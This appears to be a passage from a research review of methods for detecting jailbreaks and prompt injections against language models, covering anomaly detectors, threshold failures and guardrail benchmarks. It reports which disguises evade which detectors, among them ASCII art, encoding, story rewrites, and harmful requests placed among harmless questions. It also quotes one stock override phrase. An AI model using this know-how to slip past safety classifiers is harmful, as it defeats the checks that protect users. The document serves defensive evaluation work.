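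Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, applied a similar approach to models that accept images. They used 100 pairs of safe and plainly harmful inputs to train a small classifier at each layer, which estimates how likely an input is to be unsafe. They then trained a second network, on safe inputs only, to compress and reconstruct the list of these probabilities. The method flags an input as an attack if the reconstruction error is large. The AUC was at least 0.9997 for each of five attacks on three models.

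Both methods therefore learn from undisguised harmful requests. T3 has no harmful requests to learn from, so it can only measure how unusual a prompt is.

### A high AUC at a fixed threshold

An AUC near 1 guarantees good detection at a low false-alarm rate, but a merely high one may not. Every attack that falls below the threshold scores lower than the fraction α of benign inputs that exceed it. If the detector misses a share m of attacks, then 1 − AUC must be at least m·α, so

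detection rate ≥ 1 − (1 − AUC)/α.

An AUC of 0.9997 guarantees at least 97% detection at a 1% false alarm rate on the same benign data. With an AUC of 0.92 and a 5% false alarm rate, this lower bound on detection is negative, so the detection rate could be zero.

*Beyond AUROC* found almost exactly that. It tested MTK, three other detectors that use a model's internal states, and a simple measure of how improbable the text is, on four models and twelve families of jailbreak. The researchers first set thresholds for 5% false alarms on 200 Dolly prompts, which annotators wrote as training material for chatbots. They then applied the thresholds to prompts from real users and, separately, reset them on real users' prompts. For MTK the results were:

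| Model | False alarms on real users, Dolly threshold | Average detection, threshold reset for 5% | Average detection, threshold reset for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 23.6% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3 | 11.6% | 74.2% | 17.4% |
| Mistral | 27.2% | 60.8% | 16.0% |
| Vicuna | 25.2% | 55.4% | 36.9% |

On Llama 2, resetting the threshold reduced average detection from 96.5% to 57.0%. The averages also include near-total failures. On Llama 3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for SAA, a family of jailbreaks that end in a computer-generated string, but caught only 0.2% of them at the 5% threshold. On Llama 2, it caught 11% of SAA prompts at a measured false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Many of these prompts had nearly the same score, so a tiny change in the threshold determined whether MTK caught them.

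The choice of reference prompts made just as much difference. On Mistral, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100% when the researchers changed only the references. They also ran the published code with about 50 random seeds, and the released seed had the highest average AUC on three models and the second highest on the fourth. They don't speculate about the reason. A defender who reran the code with a different seed would probably get a worse result than the published one.

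None of the other detectors that use internal states did well either. The best, a linear probe on Llama 3, averaged 41.6% detection at the 1% threshold. The test didn't include Liang and colleagues' method. Its much higher AUC leaves less room for this kind of failure, but a threshold set on one group of users could still raise too many false alarms on another.

### Unfamiliar and harmful are different properties

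Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity would detect attacks only as far as attacks are unfamiliar and harmless inputs aren't. Ganguly and colleagues defend the first half of this assumption. They argue that attackers have to depart from natural language to exploit a model's weaknesses, so attacks must be atypical. Sommer and Paxson's objection to anomaly detection in networks was mostly about the second half. Both halves have exceptions:

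| | Familiar | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | A request for a recipe | A birthday poem at a bank's help desk, or the first question in a new language |
| **Harmful** | A dangerous request phrased as a student's chemistry question | A weapons request hidden in metaphors |

An unfamiliarity score handles the recipe and the metaphors correctly and gets the other two cases wrong.

Ganguly and colleagues did test disguises like the chemistry question. On HILL, a method that rewrites harmful commands as questions from a learner, T3 had an AUC of 0.98, with 4.4% false alarms at 95% detection. This is the best evidence that a disguise can leave traces even when it imitates ordinary requests. But HILL's questions have a recognisable style, and a detector may pick up that style. T3 and every other method did no better than chance when the team used responses that people had preferred as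 the safe set and rejected ones as the harmful set. The preferred responses contained plenty of profanity, and some pairs differed by a single word.

MTK missed SAA jailbreaks. On three of the four models, SAA prompts had fewer harmful references near them than benign prompts did, so they looked less harmful by this measure. Yet on the same three models except Vicuna, a simple test of how improbable the text is caught every SAA prompt at a 1% false-alarm threshold, because the computer-generated string is gibberish. That test caught only 9% to 17% of attacks on average, since most jailbreaks are fluent.

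Examples of harmless but unfamiliar inputs are easier to find. The network ensembles rejected most benign traffic from an unfamiliar network, and MTK's false alarms multiplied when the prompts came from real users instead of professional prompt writers. An overall false-alarm rate can also hide which users are flagged. If 1% of users write in a language missing from the reference prompts and the detector flags everything they send, their false-alarm rate is 100% even though the overall rate is about 1%.

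A defender can respond by adding the missing language or topic to the safe examples. T3 needs relatively little data for this, since its AUC reached about 0.9 on most benchmarks with 1,000 safe prompts. But every addition also makes attacks harder to detect, because it enlarges the region where they can pass as normal. A service that adds thousands of harmless poems will stop blocking people who write poems, but an attack written as a poem will look more familiar too. Where harmful and harmless poems overlap in whatever the detector measures, more benign data can't separate them, which is the overlap problem from the theory of learnability.

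## Using known attacks to train a detector for unknown ones

A defender can train a model of normal inputs but include some abnormal ones in the training data, a compromise between an anomaly detector and an ordinary attack-versus-benign classifier. The abnormal inputs can be known attacks, unrelated inputs that stand in for attacks, or anomalies generated by a program. When they are a small labelled set of known attacks, researchers often call the method semi-supervised anomaly detection, although some papers use that name for training on normal data alone.

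### The training objective

Lau, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, give an objective that includes both older designs as special cases. A loss is a penalty for wrong answers. For a detector f, let B(f) be its average loss on benign inputs, K(f) its average loss on known attacks, and S(f) its average loss on synthetic anomalies, which are points drawn at random from the whole input space. Training minimises

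s·B(f) + (1 − s)·[k·K(f) + (1 − k)·S(f)].

The weight s sets how much errors on benign inputs count, and k divides the remaining weight between known attacks and synthetic anomalies. Setting k = 1 gives an ordinary attack-versus-benign classifier, while k = 0 gives an anomaly detector that uses a flat reference density.

A classifier trained on normal data and known anomalies can mislabel new anomalies where it has few examples of either class. Lau and colleagues imagine a classifier trained on the blood pressure of healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure. A new patient has dangerously low pressure. Few healthy patients have such a reading, but even fewer of the known sick patients do, so the classifier labels the new patient healthy. Synthetic anomalies fix this by adding examples labeled "sick" at every pressure, including very low ones.

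### How a known attack can move the boundary

Adding known attacks to the training data can also make an unseen attack harder to detect, as a two-dimensional example shows. Each benign input has two independent measurements, each following a standard normal distribution. The known attack adds 2 to the first measurement. Synthetic anomalies are spread evenly over a square from −10 to 10 on both measurements. There are two unseen attacks, one that adds 3 to the first measurement and one that subtracts 3 from it. Each detector uses the best possible test for its own training mixture, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

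| Attack examples in training | Known attack (+2) | Unseen attack (+3) | Unseen attack (−3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only (k = 0) | 20% | 55% | 55% |
| Half known, half synthetic (k = 0.5) | 36% | 74% | 29% |
| Known only (k = 1) | 37% | 75% | 0% |

With synthetic anomalies alone, the boundary is a circle of radius 3.03 around the centre of the benign inputs. Adding the known attack pulls the boundary in to about 2.4 on the right. Many benign inputs lie near there, so about nine-tenths of the allowed false alarms now come from that side. To keep the total false-alarm rate at 1%, the threshold has to rise, which pushes the boundary out to about 3.7 on the left, and much of the −3 attack then falls inside it.

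If the known attack adds 6 instead of 2, training on it barely affects detection of the −3 attack, which stays at about 55%. Hardly any benign inputs lie near such a distant attack, so flagging that region causes few false alarms. In this example, training on a known attack reduces detection of other attacks most when the known attack closely resembles benign inputs.

### Artificial anomalies from network traffic

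In 2001, Fan, Miller and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Anomalies to Detect Unknown and Known Network Intrusions*, added artificial anomalies to the training data for RIPPER, a program that learns classification rules. RIPPER learns only the boundaries it needs to separate the labels in its training data, so it learns none from normal traffic alone. The researchers had first tried making its rules more specific and treating whatever the rules didn't cover as anomalous, but neither worked well.

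Their solution was to generate "near misses", which are normal connections with one feature changed:

1. Pick a feature, such as the network protocol, and count how often each value occurs.
2. For each value v, subtract its count from that of the most common value.
3. Draw that many random connections from the training data. In each one, replace the feature's value with a different value other than v.
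4. Label the altered connections "anomaly", repeat for every feature, and train on the original and altered data together.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 connections use the protocol TCP, 80 use UDP and 20 use ICMP. The program generates no anomalies for TCP, 820 for UDP and 880 for ICMP. It generates the most for rare values because a learner tends to absorb small groups of examples into broad rules. The anomalies around the ICMP connections lead the learner to write a narrow rule for those connections instead.

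Fan and colleagues trained RIPPER on normal connections from the KDD data and an equal number of artificial anomalies. It detected 94.3% of attacks without training on any. They report a "false alarm rate" of 2.02%, but this is the share of alarms raised by benign connections. Because the KDD data have about four attacks for every benign connection, the detector must have flagged about 8% of benign connections.

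The overall detection rate also comes mostly from denial-of-service attacks. The detector caught 94% of these, 67% of remote-to-local attacks and 47% of user-to-root attacks, but only 1.3% of probes. Changing one feature at a time evidently produced few anomalies that resembled probes.

They then added known attacks in groups, generating new artificial anomalies each time. The 12 resulting training sets gave 122 cases in which an attack type was missing from training, and in 92 of those cases the detector flagged at least half of the examples of that type. The artificial anomalies hardly affected how well it recognised known attacks. It is harder to tell whether training on known attacks helped it detect unknown ones, because adding each group also reduced and changed the set of unknown types left to test on.

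### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, used real but unrelated data instead of artificial anomalies. The method starts with a classifier that sorts familiar inputs into K classes:

1. Collect a large, varied set of outliers, such as pictures from the web, and keep it separate from the anomalies in the test.
2. Train the classifier further, so that it still names the class of familiar inputs but gives every class a probability of 1/K on outliers.
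3. Score new inputs by their maximum class probability, as before.

If p_y(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class of a familiar input x, and x′ is an outlier, training minimises the average of

−log p_y(x) + λ·[−(1/K)(log p₁(x′) + … + log p_K(x′))].

The second part is smallest when all K probabilities are equal, and λ sets its weight. This classifier uses the outliers only to learn when not to be confident, whereas an ordinary attack-versus-benign classifier would learn "outlier" as a separate class.

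The table gives false-alarm rates at a fixed detection rate, averaged over several kinds of anomaly. The exposure data were web pictures or ImageNet photographs for the image tests and Wikipedia sentences for the text tests.

| Familiar data | Detection rate | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 95% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 95% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
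| Tiny ImageNet (photographs, 200 classes) | 95% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups (online discussions) | 90% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC (questions) | 90% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST (film reviews) | 90% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The training outliers didn't have to resemble the test anomalies. A classifier of house numbers, exposed only to ordinary photographs, got better at detecting emojis. Variety mattered more than resemblance. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to familiar images, the network memorised the noise pattern and detected new anomalies no better than before. Images from a generative model trained for this purpose also worked much less well than real ones. Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for CIFAR-100 hardly helped, probably because ten classes are too few.

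Outliers can also be too easy to recognise. In the text tests, processing the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the familiar data significantly improved detection. Without this step, the network could pick up superficial cues, much like the dataset shortcuts in collections of prompts.

### When labelled anomalies make detection worse

Known attacks are rarely as varied as pictures from the web. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) tested the effect of taking all the labelled anomalies from one class. They chose one class as normal and another as the training anomaly, then tested on each remaining class separately. They compared detectors trained with and without the labelled anomalies, setting each threshold for 5% false alarms on normal data.

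One such pair is Deep SVDD and Deep SAD. Deep SVDD trains a network to map normal inputs close to a fixed point, and scores a new input by its distance from that point. Deep SAD also pushes labelled anomalies away from the point. Hypersphere classification, a third method in the test, does the same with a different loss. *Reimagining Anomalies* (Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues, 2024) gives this loss as h for a normal input and −log(1 − exp(−h)) for a labelled anomaly, where h measures the distance from the point. A labelled anomaly has a loss of 2.35 at h = 0.1 and 0.05 at h = 3.

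For the main test, Ye and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. The normal data were 6,000 pictures of tops, and the labelled anomalies were 600 pictures of shirts, of sneakers or of both. The table gives average detection rates over 100 runs:

| Test class | Tops only | With shirts | With sneakers | Half shirts, half sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 69% |
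| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 63% |
| Trouser | 32% | 7% | 31% | 5% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 95% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 92% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Training on shirts, which look like tops, greatly improved detection of pullovers and coats, which the detector had not been trained on, but reduced detection of boots from 92% to 29%. Training on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, improved detection of other footwear and bags without doing much harm elsewhere. The two-dimensional example shows the same pattern, though a network can also get worse because training changes its features.

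Using both classes removed most of the damage, but detection of trousers still fell from 32% to 5%. A defender who adds a second attack category can't assume it will fix every loss of detection the first one caused.

The size of the loss also depends on the method. With an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, adding shirts reduced detection of boots only from 98% to 90%, but detection of sneakers still fell from 74% to 47%.

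Ye and colleagues found similar patterns in satellite measurements and in recordings of mobile-phone radio signals. The radio data are the closest to a security problem because their anomalies are attacks that misuse the radio spectrum. Training on one narrowband attack, which resembled normal use, raised detection of another from almost nothing to 93%, but detection of two wideband attacks fell from 99% to 38% and 50%. Training on a wideband attack caused no such drop, but detection of the narrowband attacks stayed at 6% or less.

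They also calculated that the number of test examples needed to estimate such a change within an error ε grows in proportion to 1/(α²ε²), where α is the share of anomalies in the test sample. A defender can therefore measure the effect on each known category by leaving it out of training, but can't measure the effect on a category with no examples.

### General outliers against one group of anomalies

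Liznerski and colleagues compared training on broad outliers with training on a narrow set of real anomalies. They used a version of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which each digit appears in seven colours. Red digits and the digit one in any colour were normal, and everything else was an anomaly. They trained one classifier to separate normal images from handwritten letters in the same seven colours, and another, with the same loss, to separate normal images from blue anomalies only. The AUC was 0.98 with the letters and 0.75 with the blue anomalies.

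To see why, Liznerski and colleagues trained a second network to alter an anomaly until the detector scored it as normal. With the detector trained on letters, a successful change made the digit red or turned it into a one. With the other detector, the altered versions of a cyan five and a yellow eight didn't look like normal images. From this, they conclude that the other detector had learned to treat blue as the sign of an anomaly.

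The letters were unusually good outliers because they had the same colours and handwritten strokes as the test anomalies. A defender would seldom have such a close substitute for an unseen attack. The experiment also didn't combine the letters with the blue anomalies, so it doesn't show whether general outliers can correct the bias.

### Known attacks plus synthetic anomalies

Lau and colleagues tested that combination with random synthetic anomalies, and also proved a result about it. They show that, as the training data grow, the error of a suitable neural network approaches the lowest possible error. Ignoring a logarithmic factor, the gap shrinks at least as fast as

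n^(−α(q + 1)/(d + α(q + 2))),

where n is the size of the smallest of the three training sets (benign, known and synthetic) and d is the number of features. The proof assumes that the ideal score changes smoothly from one input to the next, to a degree measured by α, and that ambiguous inputs near the boundary are limited, to a degree measured by q. Synthetic anomalies help with the smoothness. If benign inputs and known attacks occupy neighbouring regions that touch but don't overlap, the ideal score jumps at the border, and a flat background of anomalies can remove the jump.

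The guarantee doesn't cover an unseen class that looks benign, because "lowest possible error" refers to separating benign inputs from the training mixture of known and synthetic attacks. The convergence rate is also extremely slow when there are many features. With d = 119, as in Lau and colleagues' network data, and α = q = 1, the exponent is −1/61, so halving the bound takes 2⁶¹ times as much data. They note that the neural network in the theorem would be impossibly large for these data, and they used a small one in their experiments.

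Adding synthetic anomalies to an ordinary classifier improved results on 19 of the 24 unknown anomaly types tested across five datasets. The scores below are for NSL-KDD and show the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all detection rates. A random detector's score equals the share of attacks in the test data. The results table lists privilege escalation as the only known type of attack, but the paper's text gives remote access instead.

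| Attack | Random | Classifier | Classifier with synthetic anomalies | Deep SAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (unknown) | 0.431 | 0.345 | 0.793 | 0.899 |
| Probe (unknown) | 0.197 | 0.180 | 0.649 | 0.871 |
| Remote access (unknown) | 0.218 | 0.543 | 0.609 | 0.391 |
| Privilege escalation (known) | 0.007 | 0.609 | 0.486 | 0.058 |

The ordinary classifier was worse than random on two of the unknown types. Adding synthetic anomalies corrected this but somewhat lowered the score on the known type. One synthetic anomaly per 1,000 real examples gave most of the improvement. Using 20 per real example gave lower scores on all four types than using one per real example.

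Deep SAD, which already models normal inputs, did better on denial of service and probes without random synthetic anomalies, but it detected the known attack poorly. Adding these anomalies to Deep SAD improved results on only 9 of the 24 unknown types. They therefore seem most useful for improving a plain classifier.

### Applying these methods to prompts

None of these five studies tested jailbreaks or prompt injections. The evidence that labelled anomalies can harm detection comes from images, satellite measurements and radio signals. Fan and colleagues used tables of network connections. Hendrycks and colleagues tested text, but their anomalies were unfamiliar kinds of writing rather than attacks.

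Lau and colleagues came closest with AdvBench, a collection of harmful text that is different from the set of harmful requests of the same name. It has two datasets for each of five kinds of harm, including spam and toxic language. In this held-out-dataset test, they trained on one dataset of each kind and tested on the others, so the training data covered every kind of harm in the test. They note that the models still generally struggled.

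Artificial anomalies are also harder to make for prompts. Lau and colleagues drew random points in a space where 384 numbers represent a sentence's meaning, but a random point may not correspond to any sentence a person could write. Fan and colleagues' approach would change a word in a harmless prompt, but changing "bread" to "fish" in a request for a recipe leaves it harmless. Their approach makes good anomalies only if small departures from normal data are usually suspicious.

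Real outliers avoid that problem, but a detector trained on them can also flag harmless text. For example, if a bank's help desk trained its detector on Wikipedia sentences as outliers, the detector would flag customers who pasted in similar text. On a general chatbot, almost any harmless text is a normal input, so there are few outliers to collect other than attacks.

Known attacks are then the obvious addition to the training data, but they can bias a prompt detector too, as Akhi showed with false alarms on harmless encoded text. Ye and colleagues' results suggest checking for missed attacks as well. This would mean training a prompt detector with and without each known category, then comparing how well the two versions detect all the other categories at the same false-alarm rate.

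## General models that judge harm

The detectors described so far learn from examples what attacks or normal inputs look like. A general judge instead has to identify the request in the text and then decide whether fulfilling it would cause harm. A new attack technique mainly affects the first step, so a judge that can identify the request in a poem doesn't need examples of earlier attacks written in verse.

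The approach fails when the judge can't decode the request. This is dangerous if the chatbot can, perhaps because the judge is a smaller model or has less time to reason. If the chatbot can't decode the request either, the failure may not matter, because the chatbot can't give a useful answer.

### The same requests, plain and disguised

A team at Google DeepMind measured how much a disguise hides. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. One of their detectors was Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify each request. Another was a probe that reads the protected chatbot's activations with a small neural network. The probe's training data included plain requests for cyberattacks and conversations that gradually build up to one, but neither of the disguises in this table:

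| Test prompts | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Plain attack requests, missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| The same requests with known jailbreaks, missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| The same requests rewritten as stories, missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Harmless coding prompts, flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions, flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |

The known jailbreaks, such as adding a suffix to the request, made almost no difference to Gemini and made the requests easier for the probe to catch. The stories caused both detectors, especially the probe, to miss more requests. Gemini flagged one in seven harmless questions about security, so it had more trouble telling harmful requests from harmless ones than handling the known jailbreaks.

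The probe's results show that a trained detector can judge harm too. The probe covers only cyberattacks, so it is a specialist if one sorts attacks by harm, but it caught most attacks that used techniques missing from its training data. This depended on its design, since a linear probe that averages its readings over the whole prompt missed 70% of the requests with known jailbreaks.

The probe also costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every request with a model as capable as the chatbot could double the cost of the service.

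### The first BELLS study

The claim that general models beat dedicated guardrails comes largely from *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025). The title refers to the idea that general methods with enough computing power tend to beat specialised ones. The paper's benchmark, BELLS, had 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreaks made from them. The paper compared commercial and open-source guardrails with six general models that were simply asked to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

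A companion post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, gives the weights behind their overall score:

score = ¼D + ¼J + ½(1 − F),

where D is the detection rate on plain harmful requests, J is the detection rate on jailbreaks and F is the false-alarm rate on plain harmless prompts. A detector that flags nothing scores 0.5. GPT-4 came first with 0.926, and the other general models scored between 0.825 and 0.896. The best guardrail, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820.

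Some guardrails detected jailbreaks but not harm. LLM Guard caught about 80% of the jailbreaks but only 0.2% of the plain harmful requests. (The main results table has these two columns swapped, as the study's separate figures for each type of harm show.) According to the post, such systems flag anything inside a jailbreak template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

The ranking is weaker evidence than it looks. NeMo is presented as a guardrail, but it was GPT-3.5 with an elaborate prompt, so it was itself a general judge. The next best guardrail, Lakera Guard, scored 0.810, within the margin of error of the weakest general model. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are built to detect jailbreaks and injections, so their failure on plain requests is unsurprising, but a defender who relied on either alone would still be exposed. The score also leaves out harmless prompts in jailbreak form,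 where the guardrails' false alarms were worst.

Models often answered prompts they had classified as harmful or refused prompts they had classified as harmless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did one or the other on about 30% of prompts, and Mistral Large on more than half. This also supports using a separate judge, because a chatbot that would answer a dangerous question may still classify it as harmful when asked about it separately.

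### BELLS-O on plain requests and answers

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger follow-up, reached a more mixed conclusion. It tested 33 systems from 17 developers and measured speed and cost as well as errors. Like the first study, it compares dedicated guardrails with general judges, not one detector per category with one detector for all categories.

For content moderation, which here means finding harm in undisguised text, they used 1,400 requests and 1,300 request-and-answer pairs covering up to 11 categories of harm. They left out borderline cases. These are the results for seven systems:

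| System | Kind | Requests: detected / false alarms | Answers: detected / false alarms | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | Dedicated | 94.9% / 0.0% | 95.8% / 0.0% | 0.19 s |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% / 0.3% | 94.6% / 0.2% | 0.72 s |
| Ministral 3B | General | 92.9% / 1.7% | 96.1% / 6.9% | 0.43 s |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% / 0.3% | 95.4% / 0.0% | 1.04 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 74.0% / 0.0% | 91.3% / 0.0% | Not timed |
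| Llama Guard 4 | Dedicated | 70.4% / 2.0% | 82.3% / 2.7% | 0.29 s |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Dedicated | 18.3% / 0.0% | 18.0% / 0.0% | 0.03 s |

The best dedicated guardrails matched the best general judges, and the differences within each kind were far larger than the difference between the leaders. The typical guardrail was about five times as fast as the typical general judge. Cost depended mostly on how the operator ran the model. Qwen3Guard cost $0.13 per 1,000 requests on a rented processor handling one request at a time, and $0.004 with large batches. gpt-oss-120b cost $0.06 through a commercial service.

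Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught many more harmful answers than harmful requests. An answer with detailed instructions is easier to recognize as harmful than a short question, which is one reason to check outputs as well as inputs.

General judges can learn shortcuts too. In a first run, Ministral 3B detected about 97% of the harmful requests, suspiciously more than any other system. An uncensored model from the same family had written some of the test prompts. After Waibl and colleagues had another model reword those prompts, Ministral's detection rate fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Ministral had probably been picking up on the uncensored model's writing style.

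### BELLS-O on jailbreaks

Waibl and colleagues built their jailbreaks from 720 plain requests, 620 harmful and 100 harmless. They separately applied eight techniques and one of five kinds of psychological manipulation to each request, for 13 techniques in all. After dropping 74 bad translations, they had 6,406 prompts. A harmless request in a jailbreak format counts as benign, so a detector that reacts only to the format raises false alarms.

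They tested 14 general judges and five dedicated detectors on this dataset and three others. BET combines up to several tricks in one prompt, WildJailbreak is a public benchmark, and In-the-Wild collects jailbreaks that people have shared online. The medians below are calculated from the results for each system:

| Dataset | Median detection, general judges | Median detection, dedicated detectors |
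|---|---|---|
| BELLS-O's own jailbreaks | 79% | 54% |
| BET | 87% | 69% |
| WildJailbreak | 86% | 57% |
| In-the-Wild | 73% | 92% |

In-the-Wild is the exception, perhaps because developers of jailbreak detectors have had years to train them on well-known public jailbreaks. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 93% of In-the-Wild but only about 18% of BELLS-O's own jailbreaks. In-the-Wild also has no verified harmless prompts, so nobody can tell how much of the high detection rate comes from flagging everything that looks like a jailbreak.

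On the other three datasets, the median false-alarm rate was 50.4% for dedicated detectors and 14.2% for general judges. Results for each technique show where the difference comes from:

| Technique | General judges: detected / false alarms | Dedicated detectors: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding (Base64, Morse code and others) | 91% / 2% | 55% / 43% |
| Rarely used language | 80% / 0% | 17% / 8% |
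| Request inside structured text | 96% / 44% | 89% / 82% |
| ASCII art | 10% / 1% | 43% / 44% |
| Sensitive words broken up | 91% / 1% | 38% / 51% |
| Nonsense suffix | 91% / 0% | 10% / 4% |
| Psychological manipulation | 86% / 17% | 71% / 70% |
| Request after harmless questions and answers | 92% / 1% | 6% / 1% |
| Request among harmless questions and answers | 89% / 1% | 7% / 5% |

In most rows, the median dedicated detector flagged harmful and harmless prompts at similar rates. Its verdict depended on the format, as with the classifier that learned to treat all encoded text as an attack. The general judges have their largest advantage in the last two rows, where the harmful request is in plain language beside ordinary questions. These prompts show little sign of a trick, but a model that processes the request's meaning can still identify the harmful request from its content.

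General judges also react to format. They flagged 44% of the harmless requests inside structured text, a format that can include orders to ignore safety training. It is debatable whether these flags are errors, because someone who attaches such an order to a harmless question may be testing an attack before using it.

Three models judged encoded requests very differently. GPT-5.2 caught 94% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones, so it evidently decoded the text. GPT-5 mini caught 29% of the harmful requests and flagged 1% of the harmless ones, so it probably couldn't read most of them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 98% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81% of the harmless ones, which suggests that it treated the encoding itself as suspicious.

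### ASCII art

ASCII art forms letters out of keyboard characters. People can read it at a glance, but a language model receives a long string of dashes, slashes and plus signs. Of the 19 systems, 17 caught less than half of the harmful requests in this form, and GPT-5.2 caught 12%. The other two, PIGuard and LLM Guard, caught 90% and 100%, but also flagged 88% and 100% of the harmless ASCII art.

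Waibl and colleagues didn't check whether a chatbot would understand and answer such attacks, so the result doesn't show how much damage they could do. They also set the general judges to reason as little as possible, to save time and money. A chatbot with more time to reason might decode a request that the same model missed as a judge. A service whose users never send ASCII art could block it, which is in effect what LLM Guard does.

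### Prompt injection and running costs

For prompt injection, Waibl and colleagues used two public collections, and two dedicated detectors did best. The table shows average rates for each task, along with the time and cost of checking prompts one at a time:

| System | Kind | Jailbreaks: detected / false alarms | Injections: detected / false alarms | Time per prompt | Cost per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
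| Lakera Guard | Dedicated | 95% / 82% | 96% / 14% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| PIGuard | Dedicated | 73% / 59% | 92% / under 1% | 0.21 s | $0.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 91% / 16% | 66% / 2% | 1.25 s | $1.05 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 88% / 15% | 69% / 3% | 2.46 s | $0.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 78% / 14% | 46% / under 1% | 2.03 s | $1.25 |

The general judges did poorly on injections partly because Waibl and colleagues asked them whether a prompt was harmful, not whether it tried to take over the model. "Ignore your instructions and write a song" is an injection, but a judge could reasonably call it harmless. The researchers acknowledge that a judge prompt written for injections might narrow the gap.

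PIGuard's lead may not carry over to other injections either. One of the two collections has been public since 2023, and PIGuard missed nearly all of AgentDojo's injections in Liu's test.

A newer general model doesn't necessarily catch more jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues compared six pairs of models, each with one model newer or larger than the other. In five pairs, the newer or larger model raised fewer false alarms, but in three of those five it also detected fewer attacks. For example, GPT-5.4 flagged 12.5% of harmless prompts and detected 86.4% of attacks, while GPT-5.2 flagged 15.9% and detected 90.5%.

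### Putting a taxonomy in the prompt

When Giarrusso and colleagues put their taxonomy of techniques in the prompt, GPT-5's detection rate on 91 successful jailbreaks rose from 65.9% to 78.0%. With the taxonomy, GPT-5 caught 13 dialogues it had previously missed and missed two it had previously caught. It missed 18 both times. If the taxonomy made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time. The gain is therefore probably real, but the researchers did not measure false alarms.

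The gain was largest (29.4 points) for attempts to make the model state falsehoods and negligible for requests for information that could cause non-physical harm. A list of tricks may help most when the request itself doesn't look dangerous.

In a second test, GPT-5 read each dialogue up to the chatbot's final reply and named the techniques likely to make the chatbot comply. On average, it named 22% of the correct families of technique without the taxonomy and 26% with it. For the more specific techniques one level down, the figures were 14% and 20%. The comparison is rough because, when GPT-5 didn't have the taxonomy, the researchers had to match its wording to their categories. But GPT-5 recognised far more attacks than it could explain, as one would expect if it mainly judged the request.

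Waibl and colleagues tried a taxonomy of harms instead. They gave four general models a short prompt, a longer one describing the job of a content moderator, and the longer one with their 11 harm categories added:

| Model | Short prompt | Longer prompt | Longer prompt with categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 93.9% | 86.1% | 89.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.5% | 91.8% | 93.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 94.5% | 96.4% | 93.6% |
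| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.5% | 84.5% | 84.5% |

The last two columns show the effect of the categories alone. Accuracy rose for two models, fell for one and stayed the same for Claude, even though the test prompts came from those same categories. The rest of the wording had a larger effect, raising Claude's accuracy by ten points and lowering GPT-5.2's by almost eight. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) also lists sensitivity to prompting as a weakness of general judges. The weakness isn't universal, since Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts for their Gemini judge without a significant improvement.

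### Constitutional Classifiers

A defender can also train a general model to judge a chosen set of harms. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow and block. For chemical weapons, for example, it lists explaining high-school chemistry as allowed and acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals as blocked.

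They turn the constitution into a detector in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Other programs translate and reword these examples and apply known jailbreak techniques to them. A language model also invents new attacks from descriptions of known ones.
3. The researchers add a large pool of harmless requests and answers to reduce false alarms.
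4. They train one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the chatbot's output.

After every token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and it stops the answer when the estimate crosses a threshold. An attack that gets past the input check can therefore still fail once the chatbot starts to write something dangerous.

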